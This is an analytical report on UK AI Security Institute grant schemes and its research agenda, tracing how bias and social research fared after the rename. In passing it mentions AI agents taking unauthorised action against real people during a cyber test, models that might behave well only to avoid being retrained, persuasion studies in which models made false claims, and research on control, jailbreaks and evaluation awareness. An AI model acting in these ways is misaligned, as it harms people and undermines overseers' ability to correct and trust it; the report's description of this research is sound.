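The method, a comparison of 25 models, looks very much like the model-focused research that the call had excluded. If the grant paid for it, assessors were willing to accept tests of models as one part of a project about harm to society. An academic might then have got a bias test funded in the same way, for example by measuring how several models rank job applicants as part of a study of recruitment.

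### The missing second phase

In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the UK government promised to invite bids for "more substantial proposals" after a first phase of about 20 exploratory grants. According to the October press release, the rest of the £8.5m would become available as further phases opened. A notice circulated at Cambridge, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, described the awards as seed grants, with larger ones planned for later rounds. The institute also planned to judge the first phase partly by whether it identified promising directions for larger grants.

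After the rename, the promise no longer appeared. The institute's grants page of about March 2025 described the scheme's aims partly in the past tense and gave no date for another round. The "What's next" section of the April announcement covered only the following 12 months of the existing projects.

One source reports a second phase. In an update dated September 2025 to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, Werner (2024) wrote that DSIT had confirmed an extension in July 2025, worth £4m to £4.5m, with a call expected in October. Werner writes for BABL AI, which audits AI systems. No official source confirms the extension, and the update is unreliable on easily checked points. Werner described funded projects on deepfakes in elections and on energy, but neither topic appears in any of the 20 project titles. He also wrote that researchers in the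 United States co-led some of the projects, but the list of winners includes no American organisation.

On the public evidence, the institute committed at most £4m through this scheme, and the remaining £4.5m never reached applicants through it. The money may have gone into another programme. The institute opened its Challenge Fund with a similar sum, £5m, on 5 March 2025, a month before it announced the winners of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, but no published document connects the two. The government has not explained the silence, so the rename may have had nothing to do with it. Societal resilience became a heading in the institute's research agenda that May, which suggests that staff were still interested in the subject.

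For social researchers, the second phase was probably the larger loss. The 20 teams, including the two working on misinformation, kept their grants, but the grants lasted only a year. A team that had spent that year winning the trust of trade unions or setting up a way to investigate incidents had expected to be able to bid for a bigger award to continue its work.

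## The research agenda of May 2025

The institute published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the rename. Ministers had said in February that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and neither subject is on the agenda. The agenda was the staff's own list of what they would study, detailed enough for an academic to compare a proposal with it. It includes a fair amount of social research, including work on how chatbots change people's opinions.

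### A list aimed partly at other funders

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has no budget or deadline, and nobody could apply for money under it. It gives a snapshot of staff's priorities at the time and invites possible collaborators to get in touch. Staff also hoped to "galvanise other research bodies" and "motivate support and funding across this research field".

For universities, that last aim could matter more than the institute's own grants. If a research council or foundation planned its spending around the list, a subject left off it could lose far more money than the institute had ever offered. But no other funder has to follow the agenda, and staff mentioned only modest ways to persuade them, namely the institute's own grants and "problem books" of concrete research challenges.

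Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, made the same appeal to other research bodies in a statement that techUK, the technology industry's trade association, included in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Peter Kyle's statement on the same page was about public confidence in AI.

Staff warned that they could not publish the full scope of their work because some of it was sensitive. They may therefore be working on subjects missing from the agenda, though a study of bias seems unlikely to need secrecy.

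### How staff chose the risks

Staff explained their choice more fully than ministers had in February. They favoured risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and risks that the most advanced AI makes notably worse. They also looked for solutions that a government-backed research organisation was best placed to deliver. They presented these as only some of their criteria.

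The document words its first criterion in two ways. When staff describe their general approach, they require severe harm "or" a threat to national security. When they later introduce the risk areas, they describe risks that could cause severe harm "and" threaten national security. Biased recruitment software could arguably meet the looser version, since it might affect millions of job applicants, but hardly the stricter one. Staff seem to have used the looser version, because they included emotional attachment to chatbots, which is not an obvious threat to national security either.

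National security therefore cannot fully explain why bias is missing. The emphasis on the most advanced AI, which was already an obstacle for discrimination research in the 2024 grants, explains more. But it does not explain every case, because the institute's own careers-advice experiment used the same general kind of language model that staff still test.

The institute may have decided which risks to leave out by how well the work suited government, since it had expected from the start to build on other organisations' work on societal effects. This is a guess, because staff did not publish an assessment of the risks they left out.

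### The six risk areas

**Cyber misuse** is the use of AI to attack computer systems. Staff had built more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding software flaws, and security specialists worked with the models directly to see how much help they could get. This is computer security research, with some experimental psychology. Staff planned to compare how well novices did hacking tasks when they had an AI model and when they had only the internet.

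**Dual-use science** concerns AI whose scientific ability could help people do harm as well as good. The research draws on chemistry and biology. Staff named the area but withheld the details.

The institute studies **criminal misuse** jointly with the Home Office and law enforcement. Staff wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded these to make a large set, which they tested on various models. Another model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The testing is machine learning work, but criminologists and lawyers could help choose which crimes to test and judge how much an answer would assist a criminal.

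**Autonomous systems** covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. It draws on computer science and safety engineering, and staff borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries for tracing possible failures.

**Societal resilience** deals with risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and public institutions. Staff planned to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, combining statistics with interviews, case studies and field observation. This is the kind of work that economists, sociologists and political scientists do. Staff called it "a new research activity for 2025", although the institute had listed effects on society among its concerns since 2023. Of the five areas described in detail, it is the only one without an example of earlier work.

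**Human influence** belongs mainly to psychology and political science. Staff run experiments in which people talk to AI systems, to look for three dangers: open persuasion or deception, one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot, and influence too subtle for users to notice. Staff also survey public attitudes to AI.

The agenda's second half is about solutions. Safeguards research draws on computer security and machine learning. Control research is meant to limit the damage from a system whose aims cannot be trusted, and alignment research is meant to give systems the right aims in the first place.

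Alignment has the widest academic reach of the three. Staff named complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. A day after the agenda came out, the alignment team wrote in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* that it expected to turn many of the gaps in current methods into well-defined problems within existing fields. The institute later published a separate set of alignment questions for the Alignment Project.

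Two other programmes, on the science of testing and on drawing out a model's full abilities, rely on statistics and machine learning. Of the ten programmes staff described in detail, only societal resilience and human influence are mainly social science.

### Where bias and free speech might have appeared

The terms "bias", "discrimination", "fairness" and "freedom of speech" do not appear in the agenda. The guidance for the 2024 grants had mentioned bias or fairness in a few sectors.

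Some of the planned research is close to the institute's earlier bias experiment. Under the heading of human influence, staff wanted to find out whether people who take AI advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The bias experiment also covered careers advice, but it compared social groups, whereas the new question is about users' wellbeing in general. A researcher could still break the results down by social class, though nothing in the agenda calls for it.

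Differences between groups come up once in the agenda, in a study of deception. The study uses a game in which one player chats with another, who may be lying, and tries to work out their gender. An AI system can play either part. One purpose was to learn whether some groups of people are easier for AI to deceive. Like research on bias, the study compares groups, but it looks at how vulnerable they are to AI rather than whether a system treats them unequally.

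Societal resilience is the part of the agenda that best fits research on discrimination. Staff said they would concentrate on sectors with the greatest impact on people's lives, especially where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". The use of algorithms to score benefits claims fits that description well. But the six examples of large-scale risks that staff then gave do not include unequal treatment.

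### Eight topics compared with the agenda

"Altered" in this table means that the agenda covers part of a topic or approaches it from a different angle.

| Research topic | In the agenda? | What staff planned to study |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring software | Absent | Nothing on how AI treats different groups of applicants |
| Content moderation by online platforms | Absent | Whether AI models refuse harmful requests, but not which posts platforms remove |
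| Political slant in chatbots | Altered | Hidden influence on users "for commercial or political ends" |
| Misinformation | Altered | The impact of AI-generated content spread on a mass scale, and dangers from unreliable answers |
| Deepfakes | Altered | Fake audio, images and video as tools for crime, such as impersonation scams |
| Worker displacement | Altered | Threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market |
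| Emotional attachment to chatbots | Present | Whether such bonds leave users open to manipulation |
| Jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) | Present | How easily people and automated attacks can do it, and how to improve defences |

Some of the altered topics would be easier for academics to adapt to than others. Deepfakes needed little adjustment, because fraud was already a large part of the subject. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, published in July 2025, lists impersonation scams among the crimes that AI already supports.

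Research on worker displacement is harder to fit into the agenda. Staff described displacement as a risk to economic stability, so a sociologist studying how a few hundred call-centre workers lost their jobs would have to explain why the case mattered nationally. The same study would have fitted the 2024 grants more easily.

### Narrower priorities, and a new home for labour research

*Navigating the uncharted*, dated 24 July 2025 on the AI Security Institute's blog, sets out the societal resilience team's four starting priorities: over-reliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on AI, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The team was also funding outside research on these priorities through the Challenge Fund, and staff rewrote the fund's list of priorities to match the agenda.

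The labour market, the "information ecosystem" (which would include misinformation) and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice became subjects that the team was interested in monitoring. The team did not drop them, but an academic would have had good reason to choose a project on financial markets over one on jobs.

The team's criteria were also looser than the agenda's and did not require a link to national security. The team looked for serious harms that current or near-term AI could cause and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. It planned to study which groups were most at risk and why. Discrimination could meet the criteria, but it was not among the team's priorities or wider interests.

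Institute staff continued to study AI's effects on work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* reported a trial in which 500 participants did tasks common to many occupations, some with a language model and others without. Participants with AI scored 25% more points on average and earned 61% more points per minute. But staff found no significant benefit on a planning task, and they treated all the results as preliminary because the sample was small. The trial measured productivity, which is only indirect evidence about whether people will lose their jobs.

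The trial was an early product of the government's Future of Work Unit, which had a research arm at the institute. On 8 June 2026, ministers placed that unit in a new body that the Treasury and DSIT run jointly, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). The AI Economics Institute will study productivity, labour markets and growth, and plans to commission outside research.

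One of its key considerations is whether the economic gains from AI are shared across regions, income groups and generations, with opportunities open to people regardless of background or gender. This is closer to fairness researchers' concerns than anything in the AI Security Institute's agenda, but it does not extend to testing individual systems for bias.

### The persuasion study

The best evidence that the institute's social science continued after the rename is a study of political persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025, so the work began before the rename and ended six days after the agenda came out. The team came from the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. *Science* published the study on 4 December 2025, as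 Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) reported in *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

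The researchers also varied how they told the models to argue, and asking for facts worked best. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, despite widespread fears about personalised propaganda. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained.

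The more persuasive methods tended to make the models less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more convincing. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that makes a great many claims may run out of reliable ones.

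This research examines how chatbots spread political claims, some of them false, and the institute published it under its new name. However, it does not cover the subjects ministers set aside. The researchers told each model which side to argue and balanced the issues politically, so the results do not show whether chatbots lean left or right without such instructions. The team also did not study whether anyone should restrict what chatbots say.

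The effects might also be smaller outside an experiment. Participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI system in everyday life.

Two follow-up studies by institute and university researchers brought the work closer to real behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The model versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. This is a reason for caution about the *Science* study, which measured only opinions.

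The other follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI systems beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The AI's advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. AI kept its lead in most of the demographic, political and psychological groups the team examined. Bias researchers make similar comparisons, but this team was testing how general the finding was.

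The three papers are somewhat encouraging for academics seeking funding because they show that the institute values experiments on people and works with social scientists at leading universities. But the academics co-wrote the papers with institute staff, and a sociologist or political scientist without those contacts would still need a funding call to apply to.

### Revisions since May 2025

The institute has not published a revised agenda. The May 2025 version is the only one posted on its blog up to 26 October 2026, and its homepage still linked to that version that month. The link is weak evidence that staff still follow every part of the document, because the homepage also still placed the institute in DSIT, three months after the government had moved it to the Cabinet Office.

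The blog gives a rough idea of what staff have done in the meantime. In September 2025 they reported a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, in April 2026 research on models' tendency to flatter users, and in June 2026 a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI. None of the 18 later posts reports a study of how AI affects people. Most deal with cyber security, the behaviour of AI agents and testing methods.

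This could be the start of a move away from social research. It could also reflect a busy few months for the security teams, which had to investigate unauthorised action that AI agents took against real people and organisations during a cyber test. The blog is also incomplete, since neither of the 2026 persuasion papers has its own post.

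## The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund was the institute's first call for applications under its new name. It opened on 5 March 2025, nineteen days after the rename, with £5m for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Its priorities did not include bias or freedom of speech, but a clause inviting other topics left some room for proposals on them. The institute has not published a list of awards, so it is unclear whether it funded any.

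In March, ministers linked the new name to grants, which they had not done in February. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presented the scheme as reinforcing the institute's "renewed security focus" and offered grants to researchers with "clear, tangible security solutions". That phrase could put off a social scientist whose project would explain a problem without solving it. The 2024 scheme had invited studies of society's weaknesses as well as remedies.

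The security language may have been a late addition. Nineteen days is a short time to design a grant scheme, so staff had probably drafted much of the call before the rename. They also still paired "safety" with "security" throughout the fund's web page.

### Four priorities and an open clause

Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Control meant human oversight of autonomous systems. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, which draws on the institute's guide for applicants, describes societal resilience as building resilience into systems and infrastructure.

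Safeguards, control and alignment mostly concern AI systems themselves, which the 2024 scheme had placed out of scope. Computer scientists therefore had far more to apply for. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, an entry in a directory of research funding, lists the fund under science and technology and under engineering and physical sciences. A sociologist who searched the directory only for social science funding could have missed it.

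Even societal resilience had a technical slant in March. The examples on the fund's page were financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, where a failure could cause widespread disruption. An economist studying whether trading software could set off a crash would have fitted in more easily than a researcher interviewing people whose benefits an algorithm had stopped.

Beyond the four priorities, AISI also welcomed "other innovative topics relevant to the safe and secure development of AI systems". Bias in hiring software could qualify, since the government's 2023 definition of AI safety covered social and economic harm. A laboratory test of whether a language model marks down women's CVs would have been ineligible in 2024 because it was research on a model, but the new call had no such rule.

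Two other parts of the wording worked against it. AISI asked for research that "aligns with AISI's remit", less than three weeks after ministers announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The clause in the official notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for advertising public contracts, also mentions only the *development* of AI, whereas much discrimination research looks at how employers, banks and public bodies use it. Research Connect's version reads "development and/or deployment", which would cover such research.

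Academics could therefore still propose research on bias under the published rules, but they would have had little reason to expect funding.

### The revised list of priorities

About three months after the launch, AISI replaced its priorities document with a version "aligned more closely with the AISI Research Agenda", so the agenda now influenced who was likely to get a grant. Staff advised applicants to read the new document before applying and arranged a webinar for 12 June where the research teams would explain what they wanted to fund.

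Neither version of the document seems to be publicly available now, so it is unclear exactly what staff added or dropped. The four headings probably survived, because the AI Security Institute's agenda also uses all four as headings. The changes were more likely in the detail.

The best clue to the revised list is in AISI's work on societal resilience. In March, that heading covered systems and infrastructure. By late July, the priorities of AISI's societal resilience team also included emotional dependence and fraud. If the revised list added these topics too, psychologists and criminologists had clear grounds to apply to a scheme that had offered them little in March. However, a listing on the Effective Altruism movement's website, also titled *Challenge Fund*, gives the final deadline but still describes the research in terms of markets, healthcare and energy grids.

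It is also unknown whether staff added human influence, the agenda's heading for research on persuasion and manipulation, which had no counterpart among the March priorities. Adding it would have mattered more to a political scientist or an experimental psychologist than any other change.

Closer alignment with the agenda cannot have helped researchers who study bias, which the agenda does not mention. But staff kept the clause allowing other topics and repeated it in a second official notice on 3 July, Contracts Finder's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* (2025), so bias research remained formally eligible until the fund closed.

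People who applied before June had written their proposals for the old list. AISI invited researchers to "apply or re-apply" but did not say which list it would use to judge the earlier proposals.

### Who could apply, and who chose

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | Challenge Fund (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead applicant | At a UK university, business, charity or public body | At a university or non-profit organisation in any country |
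| International partners | At most 30% of the grant's cost | No limit on the fund's page |
| Time to apply | Six weeks | Five months |
| Review | Outside reviewers and an expert panel, then the institute | The institute, with no mention of outside reviewers |
| Help with the proposal | Written guidance | A member of the institute's research staff |

Opening the fund to applicants worldwide exposed UK academics to more competition. In 2024 a sociologist at Leeds competed only with teams that had a British lead, but in 2025 they competed with any university or non-profit that passed the institute's checks. Computer security groups faced the same competition but had more to gain, because research on attacking and defending AI models often involves teams in several countries, and a British group could now join a bid led from California or Zurich.

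The new wording prevented businesses such as Newton's Tree, which led one of the 2024 projects, from leading bids. Confusingly, officials marked the fund in the Contracts Finder notice as suitable for small firms and unsuitable for voluntary organisations, almost the reverse of what the institute had told applicants.

The selection process changed more than the eligibility rules did. The institute ran the Challenge Fund itself instead of leaving the review to EPSRC and Innovate UK, and it gave shortlisted applicants a "research sponsor" from its own staff.

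The fund's page does not describe the sponsors' duties in detail, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) does so for its next scheme. In that scheme, sponsors judge the expressions of interest and then advise the successful applicants on scope, methods, risks and budget. To avoid "advocacy bias", AISI keeps them off the panel that assesses the full applications. It is unclear whether the Challenge Fund separated these roles too. If it did not, applicants may have had to satisfy the same small group of people at every stage.

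A sponsor was probably a clear benefit to a computer security group. The institute already had a team that tried to break models' safeguards, so the group could expect a specialist who knew the literature and might use the results. AISI told applicants that their research could feed into its testing of real models, and it offered some projects computing power.

The arrangement was riskier for a social scientist. The institute employed social scientists, and a good sponsor could help someone from outside AI safety present a study in terms the assessors would recognise. But the societal resilience work was new that year, so there were probably fewer suitable sponsors. A sponsor could also steer a project towards the institute's own questions. A proposal to study discrimination at work might have become a project on over-reliance on AI at work.

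### Waiting and getting paid

DSIT told the press that it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the institute's own timetable allowed up to 12 weeks to draw up the shortlist, typically four to six weeks to prepare the full application, and up to 12 more weeks for the decision. A team that applied on the first day could have waited until about 1 October 2025. In the 2024 scheme, applicants were due a final decision about seven weeks after the deadline.

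The original payment terms were also hard on applicants. The institute planned to pay at the end of a project, once staff had approved the final report, and would consider paying in stages only case by case. A university could usually cover a researcher's salary for a year, but a small charity might not be able to, so a social scientist who relied on a charity to recruit interviewees could lose that partner. Security researchers faced the same rule but often already had salaried staff and equipment.

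AISI changed the rule in June after hearing from potential applicants. It would now reimburse teams' spending every month. It also published guidance on eligible costs, because budgeting had been "a common source of confusion". These changes made the fund more practical for small organisations, but they came less than two months before it closed.

### The early closing date

The fund closed at 11:59am on 1 August 2025, according to both Contracts Finder notices, but the institute had originally planned to keep it open much longer. Two websites that track public tenders copied the March notice before the closing date changed or without updating it. Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* shows a two-day-old notice that would close "in a year". The other copy, also titled *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, shows a notice published five months earlier with seven months left. Both point to a deadline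 around March 2026, which fits the contract start date of 1 April 2026 that officials left in the notices.

The institute therefore cut about seven months from the application period. It set the new deadline no later than 3 July, giving academics four weeks' notice at the start of the summer holidays. A security group with a half-written proposal could probably meet the deadline, but a social scientist who was still negotiating access to a hospital or call centre and planning to apply in the autumn probably could not.

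The institute has not given a reason for the change, in the notices or elsewhere. Demand may explain it. AISI had received more than a hundred applications by June, which would have totalled more than the fund's £5m even if each had requested the minimum of £50,000. At the maximum of £200,000 each, the total would have exceeded £20m. Each shortlisted proposal also needed time from a member of the research staff, so the institute may have run short of staff to sponsor proposals before it ran short of money.

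The other likely explanation is the Alignment Project, a larger fund that the institute and its partners opened on 30 July, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. AISI encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to look for opportunities there. Staff must have been planning the new scheme when they set the August deadline, and running both would have meant two application processes for alignment research. But this would only partly explain the closure, because the new scheme did not replace the societal resilience strand. An economist working on AI and financial stability, for example, could not simply move a proposal to an alignment fund.

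### Applications without a list of winners

The institute has not published a final count of applications. It received more than a hundred in the first three months, whereas more than 300 teams applied to the 2024 scheme in six weeks. Academics may have been less interested in the new priorities, but researchers also tend to put off applying when a deadline is a year away, and businesses could no longer lead bids in 2025.

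There is also no public list of Challenge Fund awards. The institute named all 20 winners of its 2024 grants and announced the Alignment Project's first winners in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Officials last edited the Challenge Fund's two Contracts Finder notices on 27 October 2025 and recorded no award in either. Both notices carry a message that the department may still be considering applicants or may have received no suitable offers, but this is the website's standard text for closed opportunities and doesn't indicate the result.

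The institute probably funded some research through the Challenge Fund, since its societal resilience team described the fund in July 2025 as a way it was supporting outside research. If the institute spent the full £5m, it made between 25 grants (if all were the maximum size) and 100 (if all were the minimum), but it may have spent much less.

Without a list of winners, nobody can tell how the money was divided between the four priorities, how much of it stayed in British universities, whether any went to social scientists, or whether the clause on other topics ever led to a grant. A researcher could request the names and project titles under the Freedom of Information Act, since the institute is part of a government department. Asking for the subjects of rejected applications as well would be more useful, because a list of winners with no bias project could mean either that assessors turned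 such proposals down or that nobody submitted one.

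## The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the largest of the institute's three grant schemes, pays for research on alignment and control. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15m and had grown to £27m by February 2026. It has funded 60 projects. Theorists in computer science, mathematics and economics could apply for up to £1m, five times the institute's previous maximum, to work on problems close to their existing research. Researchers who study discrimination received no similar offer. The rename probably explains little of this, because the institute was already studying how people might lose control of AI, and ministers never told it to stop.

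### Where the £27m came from

The institute shares the cost with other governments, companies, charities and private investors. Nine partners joined it at the launch, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026, six more had joined and total funding had risen by £12m, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

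| Type of backer | Who | Amounts given in the two announcements |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | The institute, UKRI, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research | None |
| Public and research bodies abroad | The Canadian and Australian AI Safety Institutes, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | £5.6m from OpenAI, up to £5m in cloud computing credits from Amazon |
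| Charities and private investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

The government did not state its own share in either announcement. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27m total and nearly half of the new money in February. UK public bodies therefore contributed at most £21.4m, or 79% of the total. That maximum could fall to £16.4m if the total also includes Amazon's credits, which is unclear. The true figure must be lower still, because eleven other partners from outside the UK public sector also contributed.

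Universities and charities received ordinary grants. Companies could instead receive venture capital, in which a private investor takes a stake in the firm. In its answers to applicants, AISI promised to cover 100% of eligible costs, whereas EPSRC pays 80% of a project's full economic cost. The percentages are not fully comparable, because AISI accepted overheads only if they directly supported the project. Still, a university was likely to recover more of its spending than it would with an EPSRC grant.

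### Alignment as a set of problems for other disciplines

The scheme carried out a plan that the AI Security Institute's alignment team had published in May 2025. The team wanted to find experts outside alignment and pay them to solve the alignment problems that fell within their fields. It thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

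UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two broad questions behind the call. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when they try to. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Staff broke these questions down by discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own field.

Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from a given amount of data, is one example of how an academic question changes when it is applied to alignment. A learning theorist might prove that a training method produces the right behaviour 99.9% of the time, and would usually treat the remaining failures as random. The alignment team worried about a model that could choose when to fail, because even a 0.1% failure rate would not be reassuring if the failures came at the worst possible moments.

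#### Complexity theory: checking an answer you could not have found

Complexity theorists, who study how much computing effort problems take, have long asked what a weak checker can learn from a powerful helper it has no reason to trust. A person supervising a more capable AI system is in much the same position as the checker.

Many questions in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concern debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the more truthful and useful side, and training rewards the winner. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy, because the opponent needs to expose only one flaw.

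That hope fails for some arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with an error hidden in it, and the honest side may know the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. The effort of writing such an argument grows fairly slowly with its length, but the effort of refuting it can grow exponentially. For an argument of 30 steps, writing it might take effort proportional to 30², or 900, while refuting it might take effort proportional to 2³⁰, which is more than a billion.

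A newer version, prover-estimator debate, is designed to avoid this problem. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a claim to examine further, and the process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. The estimator only has to give sensible probabilities, not locate the hidden error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, the prover's claims are correct most of the time if both systems play as well as they can.

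However, their proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, so it would be too slow to use on large problems. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and asked applicants to prove it or find a counterexample. It also asked which natural assumptions would make a fast algorithm possible. Complexity theorists work on questions of this form and could settle this one without any experience training language models.

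It is less certain how much the answer would help with real AI systems. The theorem applies only if small errors in the pieces don't overturn the final answer, and staff expect that condition to fail at least once in most practical problems.

#### Economics: paying an agent whose options you do not know

*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a post in the institute's series on the fund's research areas, starts from the familiar problem that an employer cannot watch everything an employee does, so the pay has to make good behaviour worthwhile. For an AI system, the rewards it receives in training take the place of pay.

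One of the questions builds on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Suppose a salesman keeps half of whatever he brings in. His employer knows of one method that would bring in £100 and cost the salesman £20 in effort, leaving him £30 better off. He may know other methods that the employer doesn't, but he will switch to one only if it leaves him with at least £30. Any such method must bring in at least £60, so the employer keeps at least £30. Carroll showed that profit-sharing of this kind gives the employer the best guarantee available when the employer doesn't know all the salesman's options.

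The guarantee disappears if the salesman can do serious harm. His pay cannot fall below zero, so he might prefer a gamble with an even chance of bringing in £200 or losing his employer £1,000. On average, he would make £50 and his employer would lose £450. Carroll's result assumes that no such option exists. Nobody can safely assume that about an advanced AI system, so the institute asked economists to find the best arrangement when the employer has to balance the risk of harm against the usefulness of the model.

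The analogy fails in one respect, because training roughly rewrites a model's preferences, which an employer cannot normally do to an employee. A model that knows it is in training might therefore behave well only to avoid being changed. Few economists have studied people in that position, so the problem is new to them as well.

#### How open the call was to newcomers

Staff recruited people from well outside AI safety. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to a conference in London that October. He said he wanted more experts in theory and software verification, including people new to the field.

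The Alignment Project was more open to established researchers new to alignment, such as mathematicians, than to people new to research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* encouraged applications from people "just beginning to explore" the subject. But in its answers to applicants, AISI warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered relevant work. PhD students could not lead a bid unless the university employed them.

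### The first round

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Funding was about as competitive overall as for the 2024 grants, but the largest round of rejections came earlier in the process.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants (2024) | Alignment Project (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
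| Success rate, all applicants | Below 7% | Below 7.5% |
| Success rate, shortlisted applicants | 24% | 59% |
| Average award | At most £200,000 | About £450,000 |

About seven in eight applicants failed at the first stage, where they had 500 words to describe the problem and their solution. The institute's own researchers judged these forms. They had only a week, as applications closed on 10 September and results were due on 17 September, though they may have taken longer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

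Dividing £27m by 60 projects gives an average award of £450,000, though the average in cash would be lower if the total includes computing credits. At the same average, the original £15m would have paid for 33 projects, so the money added by February may have nearly doubled the number of winners.

The winners came from only eight countries. AISI published a full list of them, which it has not done for the Challenge Fund, but neither it nor the government gave a count by country or discipline in its announcement. When AISI chose three projects to illustrate the range, none was led from a British university:

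- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are studying incentives and information in AI systems. One strand concerns memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which an employer cannot do with a person, and this may offer a new way to shape its behaviour.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With today's procedures, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this lets them steer a model towards safer solutions.
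- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

Bergemann and Morris's grant is the best evidence that the recruitment plan worked. The institute's economics questions drew on their earlier research, and they then won funding to apply that research to AI.

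Other winners were abroad too. Ben Van Roy at Stanford will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, won two years of support for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when somebody is testing them. DSIT itself is funding that work. AISI had recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, so it was evidently flexible about their length.

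These examples show that UK academics had to compete with some of the strongest departments in the world, but there are too few of them to judge how British universities did overall. The call set no limit on the share of money that could go abroad.

### How fairness and social research could fit in

Biased recruitment software is an alignment problem in the everyday sense, because an employer who installs it presumably does not intend it to mark down women. But the call covered only actions that endanger collective security, and a biased shortlist is hard to describe that way.

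None of the questions AISI answered for applicants was about bias, but its answers on related subjects suggest how it would have replied. AISI said data privacy was relevant "if linked to AI safety and security risks". It welcomed work on governance, policy and international relations if it fitted the priorities, and was open to "innovative topics relevant to AI safety" beyond the listed areas. So the rules did not bar a fairness proposal, but it had to meet all five criteria, the first of which was relevance to the project's aims.

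Cognitive science offered social researchers the clearest route to funding. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so models learn any mistakes that raters make consistently. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether ratings improve when raters discuss them first, or when more confident raters' judgments are given more weight. It also calls for trials of how well people can audit an AI system's work, since an auditor who sees almost nothing but harmless activity may stop paying attention before the rare dangerous case appears.

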